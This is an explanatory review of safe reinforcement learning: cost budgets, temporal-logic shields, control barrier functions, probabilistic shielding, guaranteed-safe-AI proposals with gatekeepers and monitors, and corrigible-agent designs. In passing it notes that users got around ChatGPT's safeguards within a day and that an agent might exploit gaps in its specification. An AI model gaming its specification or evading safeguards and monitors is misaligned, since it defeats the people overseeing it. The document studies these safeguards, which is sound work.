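The limit on the chance of a fire takes no account of how bad the fire is. It would equally allow one that cost a million. CVaR does take severity into account. For the worst share α of trips, the formula is

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of ( ν + E[ max(0, C − ν) ] / α )

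where ν ends up at the cost that marks the start of the tail. The worst 1% of the second robot's trips are 100 trips in 10,000. One of them costs 10,000 and the others nothing, so their average is 100, ten times the limit. But the designer has to choose α with care. Over the worst half of trips, the average would be only 2.

Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most researchers replace them with something easier. One substitute is a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it within the limit keeps the probability within the limit too. But the substitute can be too strict. Suppose the limit is 0.001, and a robot enters a danger zone on one trip in 2,000 and stays for ten steps. Its probability of being unsafe on a trip is 0.0005, which is within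 the limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.005, which exceeds it.

An almost-sure limit must hold with probability one, so it rules out the fire, however rare. A limit on the total is easier to enforce if the agent tracks how much of its allowance is left. If a robot is allowed three scuffs per trip and has made two, it may make only one more, so the limit on the total becomes a limit on the next step.

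Stricter limits usually reduce reward. An almost-sure ban on crashes would confine the delivery robot to the slow route and lower its reward from 8 to 6. The other limits are equivalent in that example because every crash has the same cost and no trip has more than one, so each limit in effect caps the probability of a crash. They differ only when accidents vary in severity or number.

### Can a cleverer reward replace the budget?

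Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot, in general, replace the budgets and multipliers in constrained tasks with a reward that builds in the caution. They prove a similar result about risk. Most people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function, such as a square root, to the total. The square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the square root of the gamble's outcome averages about 1.66.

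In general, no reward collected step by step can reproduce this curve. If two rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant. A designer can sometimes find a reward that does so in one environment, but this takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward may produce different behaviour elsewhere. The same paper proves that, outside trivial cases, a single reward cannot express a strict order of priorities or the aim of maximising the lowest of several scores.

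*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which sets of acceptable policies a reward can make optimal while every other policy does worse. For some very simple sets, no reward can do this. Suppose a robot cleans two rooms with two products, A and B, and has to use each product in exactly one room. It may use A then B, or B then A. If both plans are optimal, then A and B must be equally good in the first room and equally good in the second, so using A in both rooms is also optimal. For a similar reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent may choose any of four directions.

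The failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. For each condition they tested, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets had one. For any finite environment, their algorithm efficiently constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But a task that has a suitable reward in each of several environments may have no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a robot that has to work in houses its designers have never seen.

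All these results assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the robot's state recorded which product it had used in the first room, a penalty for using it again would be enough. An agent that tracks its remaining budget also stores information about the past in its state. The drawback is a larger state space, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

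### Reward and violations in benchmarks

In simulation, researchers can count violations directly. Safety Gym established this approach in 2019, and unconstrained agents tested in it earned high returns but behaved unsafely. Its successor, Safety Gymnasium, is now a common benchmark. In the tasks Wagner and colleagues used, agents incur a cost for touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit.

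Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of safety, during or after training, for CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, three of the best-known algorithms. Many other algorithms for expected-cost budgets have a guarantee only once training has converged. Guarantees that also cover training are more common among methods for limits that hold at every step.

*CAPSULE* (2026) shows why reward and violations have to be read together. It tests a method that corrects the agent's actions using a learned model of how the robot moves. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than its rivals, but it did so by ignoring the constraints and had the most violations. The new method had the fewest violations and a competitive reward. Each figure is an average over only five training runs of a million steps each.

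*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a fairer comparison on Safety Gymnasium by comparing rewards only among methods that keep to the cost limit. Its own methods treat safety as surviving each step, while the benchmark limits the total cost. They still cut violations substantially compared with an unconstrained agent and kept a competitive reward, except on CarButton, where a simulated car has to press buttons. There, one of the methods with a fixed penalty weight either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The two-route robot has the same problem with penalty weights on either side of 200.

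A method can also score well at the end of training after breaking the constraint earlier. *CRAX* (2026) trains every method for 500 million steps, averages the results over ten runs, and records how far each method exceeded its cost budget during training. On two navigation tasks, Point Push and Point Circle, every method broke the constraint noticeably, because the agent had to find out which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it. The methods that learned fastest did not always end with the highest reward.

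*CSPO* (2026) measures how often an algorithm exceeds its limit after the first 30% of training, and how long it takes to get back under. Its own algorithm seldom exceeded the limit and usually recovered quickly. Recovery took longer where small changes in the policy had large effects on cost, because the algorithm takes smaller steps there to avoid overshooting and losing reward. Both measures use the average cost over a block of training, so a single disastrous episode could go undetected.

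### Someone has to write the cost function

All these benchmarks come with a cost function. Their designers decided which objects are hazards and how fast is too fast, and the simulator reports each violation without error. In a real house, the owner or the manufacturer has to make those decisions and build sensors that detect the damage. They also have to decide how to weigh different kinds of damage, such as how many scuffs are as bad as one broken vase, because a single budget adds them all together.

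The delivery robot's cost function counts only crashes. The robot could stay within its budget of 0.01 and still scuff the wall on every trip, since a scuff has a cost of 0. A tail limit or an almost-sure limit on the same cost would not prevent this. Unless the designers can learn the cost function from people's behaviour or judgements, they have to add scuffs and every other kind of damage they want the budget to cover themselves.

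## Can rules written in logic be enforced while an agent learns?

A cost budget adds up damage but doesn't track order or timing. Many rules for a household robot depend on both, such as staying out of the hall until the baby is awake or repeatedly returning to its charger. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation that computer scientists first used for checking programs, can express such rules exactly. A program can then check the agent's actions against these rules during learning and block an action before a violation becomes unavoidable.

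### Never, always eventually, and not until

An LTL formula describes a run, which is an endless sequence of states. Its basic symbols, such as "broken" or "charging", are true or false in each state. Formulas combine these symbols using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and four operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, G φ means that φ always holds, and F φ means that φ eventually holds. φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds until then.

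| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The vase never breaks | G ¬broken |
| The robot always eventually returns to its charger | G F charging |
| The robot does not enter the hall until the baby is awake | ¬hall U awake |

A run that violates a "never" rule does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call a rule a safety specification if every violation shows up this way after finitely many steps. An "always eventually" rule is not a safety specification, because however long the robot has been away from its charger, it may still go back, so no monitor could report a violation. A "not until" rule is only partly about safety in this sense. Entering the hall while the baby sleeps is a violation at a definite step, but the formula also requires the baby to wake up eventually, and no finite run can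 show that it won't.

Alshiekh and colleagues enforce only safety specifications. A designer can often turn another kind of rule into a safety specification by adding a deadline, as in "never go more than 100 steps without charging".

### An automaton that runs beside the agent

A computer can translate any LTL safety rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads which symbols are true at each step and changes state accordingly. In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot on a grid must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. An automaton for this rule needs one state for each count of 0, 1 or 2 consecutive steps on a bomb, and another for "violated". Each step on a bomb raises the count by one, and each step elsewhere resets it to 0. A third consecutive step on a bomb leads to "violated", which the automaton can never leave.

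The robot's position alone does not determine whether it may stay on the bomb for another step, so engineers add the counter to the state, as they do with a remaining budget. On a nine-by-nine grid, this gives at most 81 × 3 = 243 permitted states. A rule about the past then becomes a ban on certain states, but every extra rule multiplies the number of states again.

### Shielding in a corridor

Blocking only the actions that break the rule at the next step can be too late, since a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore compute in advance which states still leave the agent a way to keep the rule. A component called a shield then keeps the agent in those states.

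Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4, and cell 4 is a drop. The action "right" moves the robot forward one or two cells, and the robot can't control which. "Left" moves it back one cell, except in cell 0, where the action has no effect. "Stay" leaves it where it is. But cell 3 slopes so steeply that a robot there slides into cell 4 whatever action it takes.

The calculation runs backwards from the drop. It starts with the cells that are not the drop, W₀ = {0, 1, 2, 3}, and repeatedly removes every cell from which the robot cannot be sure of staying in the set:

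Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action has all its possible next cells in Wₖ }

The first round removes cell 3, because every action there ends in the drop. The robot can always stay put in cells 0, 1 and 2, so the calculation stops at {0, 1, 2}. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in this set.

| Cell | Possible results of "right" | Does the shield allow "right"? |
|---|---|---|
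| 0 | 1 or 2 | yes |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | no |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | no |

A check that looked only one step ahead would allow "right" in cell 1, since neither cell 2 nor cell 3 is the drop. But a robot in cell 3 can no longer avoid the drop.

Suppose there is a reward in cell 2 and both lengths of move are equally likely. A robot that starts in cell 0 and keeps moving right falls into the drop a quarter of the time. With the shield, it can learn to go back to cell 0 and try again whenever it lands in cell 1. It then reaches the reward in three moves on average and never falls.

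This calculation is a simple case of a safety game, which treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible result. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment behaves as the model allows, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action and the agent never breaks the rule. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could make a violation unavoidable in some environment consistent with the model.

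The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice after the agent makes it. When it replaces a choice, designers can either penalize the action the agent proposed or give that action the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

For more complicated rules, the shield can work out limits that nobody wrote down. In another example from the same paper, a tank must never reach 100 litres, and once its valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second. The shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because at 94 the inflow could bring the level to 100 before the valve can close again.

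Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car that learned to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. It moved three pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the test.

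Walls don't move, and the simulator reports their distance without delay. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends shields to delayed observations and tests them in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. If the corridor robot was in cell 0 when its sensors last reported and has since moved right, it may now be in cell 1 or 2, so a shield that allows for the delay has to block a second move to the right.

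### Safe sets for continuous motion

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed one by one like the cells of a grid. Reachability analysis does the same backward calculation for continuous systems. It finds the states from which no steering or braking can keep the car out of the unsafe region.

A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20. If it is driving straight towards a wall 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash, just as nothing can save the robot in cell 3.

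With more variables, the exact calculation soon becomes too large. A grid with 100 points for each of six variables has 10¹² points. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a cheaper method that starts from a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Let ρ(x) be a measure of safety in state x, such as the distance to the wall, which must not fall below zero. The method then defines

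h(x) = the lowest value that ρ reaches if the machine starts the manoeuvre in state x

For the braking car, h is the distance to the wall minus v²/10. The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set. It may not be the largest safe set, since a car that can't stop in time may still be able to swerve.

### The barrier inequality

Once designers have a suitable h, they can use it to correct a learned policy at every moment. A control barrier function is a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and for which some available control u always satisfies

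ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = κh with κ > 0. The inequality lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the edge of the safe set, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all on it. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. With α(h) = κh, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−κt), which is never negative if h(0) ≥ 0.

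Suppose a robot can set its speed directly, h is its distance from a wall in metres, and κ is 1 per second. Its speed towards the wall may then be at most h metres per second. If the policy outputs 2 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, the filter does nothing. At 1.5 metres, it reduces the speed to 1.5 metres per second. In general, the filter applies the permitted control closest to the policy's output.

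A simpler condition, ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, would also keep the robot safe, but the robot could never move towards the wall. Ames and colleagues stress another advantage of the barrier inequality. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside the safe set, h is negative, so the inequality forces h to rise and the robot moves back towards safety.

A barrier often has to account for speed as well as distance to an obstacle, because a car's brakes change its speed first and its position only later. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the car's own speed and τ is the minimum time gap. With a gap of two seconds, a car at 20 metres per second has to stay at least 40 metres behind. They demonstrated the barrier on a small wheeled robot that followed another robot, while a second barrier kept the follower in its lane.

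Real sensors and motors don't match the mathematics exactly. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports tests of a learned barrier filter that corrected a ground robot's controls 200 times a second. Measurement noise and errors in the model of the robot occasionally pushed the value of h slightly below zero. The robot never collided with anything, because the designers had added a small buffer zone around the obstacles.

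Another response to noise is to use the barrier during training, so that the policy itself learns to keep its distance. *CBF-RL* (2025) trains with both a filter and a reward based on the barrier, and aims to make the robot less dependent on a filter once it is deployed. But if engineers then remove the filter, nothing enforces the inequality. *FAITH* (2026) keeps a learned filter in place on a humanoid robot with 29 joints. If the filter predicts that no safe action is left, it tries to minimise the worst harm. In a demonstration, the robot regained its balance after a light push without touching the boxes around it. The paper gives no formal guarantee and no collision statistics for the real robot.

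### Shields that permit some risk

In the corridor, the shield blocks "right" in cell 1 even if the robot moves two cells only once in a million tries. A rule that allows no risk may block nearly everything, so designers may prefer a shield that keeps the probability of a violation below a limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common version of this idea provides no safety guarantee. It blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, so a series of permitted actions can still exceed the overall limit. They also prove that no shield can both always keep the risk within a limit and leave unchanged every policy that already does so.

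In their counterexample, a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a careful action and a reckless one that is certain to break a vase, and the probability of breaking a vase must not exceed 50%. A policy that is reckless in just one room, whichever it is, stays within this limit. But a shield that permits the reckless action in both rooms also permits a policy that always breaks a vase. A safe shield therefore has to block the reckless action in at least one room, which rules out an acceptable policy. At best, it can permit a set of policies that cannot be enlarged without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from records of past behaviour, but may need very large records to make them permissive.

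*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having the agent divide up its permitted risk in advance. In the example, the agent starts with a permitted risk of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, since these average 0.5. The shield then lets it be reckless only on the left. Another agent can choose the opposite split. The shield therefore never relies on a guess about what the agent would have done in the other room. The paper extends *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which assumes known probabilities, to cases where they have to be estimated.

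### Where does the model come from?

The corridor guarantee assumes that "right" moves the robot at most two cells. If the robot sometimes slides three on a wet floor, the shield can allow a move that takes it from cell 0 to cell 3. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a model is the main drawback of shielding, but consider it unavoidable because nothing else can establish which actions are safe in which states. The model can be rough and only has to cover what matters for the rule. For example, the model for their tank shield needs to include limits on the flow of water, but not the heater's energy use, which the agent is learning to reduce. Whether a model can cover a whole city is a harder question, and it arises for every proof about agents in the open world.

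Several recent methods learn the missing part of the model from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues try each action many times in a simulator and compute a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. The shield then uses the worst values in those ranges. With 95% confidence, all the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and if they do, every policy the shield permits meets the limit. In six simulated tasks, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields based on single estimates often missed it when there was little data. Agents using the range-based shields earned less reward at first, and with very little data it was sometimes impossible to build such a shield.

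An agent that learns outside a simulator needs protection from the start. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes while the agent trains. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. Without a shield, it learned a policy that was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes and earned a reward of 9.57, while with a shield the rate fell to 0.0% and the reward to 5.12.

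That result required the shield to look 100 steps ahead. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road again and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. In another task, where an aircraft had to avoid a second plane, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because it had little data about the alternatives. To collect such data, they accept some loss of safety during training and let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it.

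Other methods learn to predict safety directly, without estimating a full model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, tested one in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. The shield estimates the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next crossing, will be safe, rather than judging single steps. It makes risky manoeuvres less likely but does not forbid them. On the larger of two maps, the agent committed 87% fewer violations during training than the same kind of agent without a shield, and 83% fewer than one with an adjustable penalty weight. When the researchers trained the safety estimator in advance, the agent committed almost no violations.

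The guarantees of such methods are only as reliable as their predictions. *ProSh* (2025) states that its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned function estimates the risk of its backup policy. Its theory covers only deterministic environments.

### Rules that finite data cannot settle

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that collecting more data does not always guarantee that an agent will learn to satisfy a formula almost as reliably as possible. They consider an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. For any chosen accuracy and confidence, they require some number of trials to be enough in every environment of a given size. This is possible only if a fixed number of steps always determines whether the agent has satisfied the formula. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but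 "never fall" and "eventually reach the goal" do not.

The reason is that an important event may be too rare to observe. Suppose a robot has to press one of two buttons at every step. Most presses do nothing, but with probability p one button opens the way to a safe room and the other drops the robot into a pit. Until one of these events happens, the robot can only guess which button is which. The probability that it sees one within N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 1% for 10,000 presses and a p of one in a million. To learn the right button with 90% confidence, it needs at least about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed number of presses is always enough.

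An ordinary discounted reward avoids this difficulty because a fall that is likely to happen only after a million steps barely affects the return. Under a rule that the agent must never fall, that fall counts in full, however late it happens. According to Yang and colleagues, the designer can address the difficulty by setting a time limit, accepting whatever accuracy the data allows, using a weaker version of the formula, or supplying extra knowledge about the environment.

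Shields built from a correct model and learned shields both rely on extra knowledge of this kind. No number of trials can prove that the probability of slipping is zero. After 1,000 moves without a slip, it could still be about 0.3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that none has a probability below a stated minimum.

### Every symbol needs a sensor

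The formula ¬hall U awake is useless unless something detects whether the baby is awake. Formally, a labelling function assigns each state the symbols that are true in it. This is easy in a simulator. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing a submarine game, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free.

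A household robot would need a camera and a classifier. If the classifier classifies a sleeping baby as awake, the shield will let the robot into the hall, and the automaton will record no violation. The same problem limits how general a rule can be. A designer can easily write G ¬harm, but harm has no agreed definition that a detector could apply.

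## Can it be proved in advance that an agent will keep to a constraint?

Tests can show that an agent breaks a constraint, but they can't prove that it never will. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues use this example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to argue that the developers of dangerous AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think meeting such standards will take mathematical guarantees as well as tests.

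### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts, and they grade each by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The corridor robot's shield has a small version of each part: a list of possible moves, a rule against reaching the drop, and a backward calculation.

| Part | What it must deliver | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
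| World model | Predictions of what each output would lead to, in enough detail to express the specification | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | A formal statement of which effects, or how much risk, society accepts | The intuitions of a panel of judges | Hand-written formal rules for safety in a broad sense |
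| Verifier | A quantitative guarantee that the agent meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

The world model doesn't have to be exact, but it must not leave out anything that could happen. Where designers can't put probabilities on events, such as what a person will do next, the model can list the possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the agent against every one. For example, a model of a toddler might assume only that she moves at no more than 2 metres per second, in any direction. A proof from this assumption holds for every toddler who is no faster. But after five seconds she could be anywhere within 10 metres, so a robot that has to plan five seconds ahead may not be able to move at all.

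The specification has to be one the agent can satisfy completely. Otherwise the agent would always have a reason to keep searching for a slightly better score, and might find a gap in the rules.

A plan can be verified as safe even if the neural network that produced it is a black box. In one version of the proposal, the agent submits each plan with a proof that it is safe, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the plan is carried out. Finding a proof can be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one.

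The specification for a household robot, one of their examples, includes tidying rooms, fetching things and "ensuring no harm comes to humans", so someone would still have to define harm.

### One in a million, if the model is right

Suppose a verifier proves that, in the world model, a household robot injures someone with a probability of at most one in a million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters, such as a loose stair carpet. In that case the proof gives no information about the real house, and the probability of injury could be anything up to 1. The overall bound is therefore

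P(injury) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Even if an omission led to an injury only one time in ten, the total would be about 0.1%. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would hardly change either number, while halving the chance of an omission would halve both.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote. If the model has at most an ε probability of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this minimum is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. They suggest that developers could prove an agent safe for a limited period and shut it down at the end unless a new proof is ready. Someone still has to estimate ε from experience with the real world, because the verifier can't supply it.

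Proponents of formal guarantees have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so if such systems are possible, good enough models are too. This last argument is not sufficient, because the accurate model might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody could audit it, and they concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour.

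### What critics think nobody can model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for bugs. This check could not guarantee a safe landing, because a short circuit could still have ruined it. Dickson expects that proofs about AI systems will cover, at best, rough approximations of their behaviour over short periods.

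The two sides have argued in most detail about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson holds that finding out whether a new virus is harmless would mean simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a guarantee can be cautious instead of precise. To rule out infection, it would be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current methods. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress" in microbiology.

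Steve Omohundro, another co-author, would leave the biology out of the proof. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make any others. That is much easier to prove, but only because the board has the harder job of deciding which sequences are safe.

A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that some constraints are hard to state even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state the rule that it must never send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the programmer would have to describe every way the program could damage any system on the internet. A verifier doesn't solve this problem, which designers also face when they try to list all the side effects of a household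 robot.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 proposal was drafted but rejects its core claims, also objects that its supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but about general AI when arguing that it is important. Ammann largely accepts the narrower scope. She considers the approach unsuited to chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

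She would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to establish that the backup could still take over safely a couple of steps from now. Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a monitor is a sensible precaution against the 1% chance that the model is wrong. The monitor helps only if a safe backup exists and the error shows up in the measurements before it causes harm.

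### A research programme turns to software

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme started in 2024 and aimed to have advanced AI do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

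The plan has changed a great deal since then. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had cancelled a phase meant to train specialised AI systems, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the same abilities soon. The agency moved £18 million from that phase into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned round of applications to physical systems, although projects already under way continued. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.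 Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

Proofs have worked best for software. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take a great deal of expert labour, but that is changing quickly, and AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems. Proof checkers are also difficult to game, because they accept a program only if the proof covers every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by handling only those tests.

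Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the other two parts of the proposal, the specification and the world model, easier to get right. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved that it adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Everyone agrees on what addition is, and the proof needs no model of the outside world. A household robot has no such agreed specification, and a proof about its behavior needs a model of the house. An AI system could prove overnight that the robot never breaks a vase in that model, but if the model leaves out the cat, the proof may not hold in the real house. Ammann's plan acknowledges that as proving becomes easier, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and it funds tools to help people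 examine them.

### Limits from computability and complexity

Some limits on proof do not depend on how well the world is modelled. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems that establish such limits and concludes that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. One of them, Rice's theorem, shows that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way.

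No checker can determine, for every robot, whether it will ever break a vase. For any program P, someone could build a robot that runs P and then breaks a vase. This robot breaks a vase only if P finishes, so a checker that worked on every robot could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the same construction to prove that no general test can determine whether an agent that hackers have altered will ever misbehave.

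This rules out a perfect checker for all agents, but a proof about a particular agent may still be possible. Omohundro argues that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. A gatekeeper can also reject every plan without a proof. It will reject some safe plans, which makes the agent less useful but doesn't reduce its safety.

The theorem does not apply to restricted systems. The grid robot that must not stay on a bomb has at most 243 permitted states, and a computer can check them all. A time limit has a similar effect, since a computer can in principle check everything that could happen in the next 20 steps. But if ten different things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences to check.

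Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that this kind of growth makes verification impractical. The paper's main result on verification is that checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, even if the verifier tolerates a small error. This means that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of safety quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that confirms every true claim. An agent whose input consists of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

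Yao assumes that the agent can produce any pattern of safe and unsafe outputs on a large set of inputs, that safety means no catastrophe on any input, and that society tolerates less error as agents become more capable. The first assumption describes a large, unrestricted neural network. But designers can put a simple filter between the network and the motors, such as a barrier that limits a robot's speed near a wall, and then they only have to verify the filter. The result is also about the hardest cases, and engineers can avoid many of those by choosing simpler designs.

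Nayebi is more optimistic about limited periods, and states that a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within a set number of steps. This claim seems too strong. An agent might draw 100 random bits and break a vase only if they satisfy some complicated logical formula. Deciding whether its risk is exactly zero then means deciding whether the formula has a solution, and no efficient method for that is known. Random trials could easily miss a solution that comes up once in 10³⁰ draws.

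### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's main contribution is a design for an agent whose objectives make it accept correction. Researchers call such an agent corrigible. It lets people switch it off, doesn't interfere with the switch, and builds the same behaviour into any agents it creates. The design has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
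3. Say only what is true.
4. Have little impact on the world.
5. Do the task.

The fourth is a form of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Since the agent may not see the whole situation, Nayebi calculates the change from the agent's beliefs about it.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. To keep the task score from outweighing the other four, Nayebi limits it to between −B and B and requires large enough gaps between the weights. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10, its weight is 1, and every avoidable impact lowers the fourth score by at least 0.1. The task can then change the sum by at most 20, so α₄ must be more than 200. Weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet all the conditions. If the smallest impact lowered the fourth score by 0.001, α₄ would have to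 exceed 20,000, and if impacts could be arbitrarily small, no weight would be enough.

Nayebi proves that in a single-round game, every optimal policy for this sum waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and puts all of this before the task. The agent can act without permission, ask first or switch itself off. Because it always asks, the quality of what it does depends heavily on the person who answers. Nayebi proves separately that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. Guaranteeing a benefit requires assuming that the person switches the agent off whenever acting is expected to be worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average.

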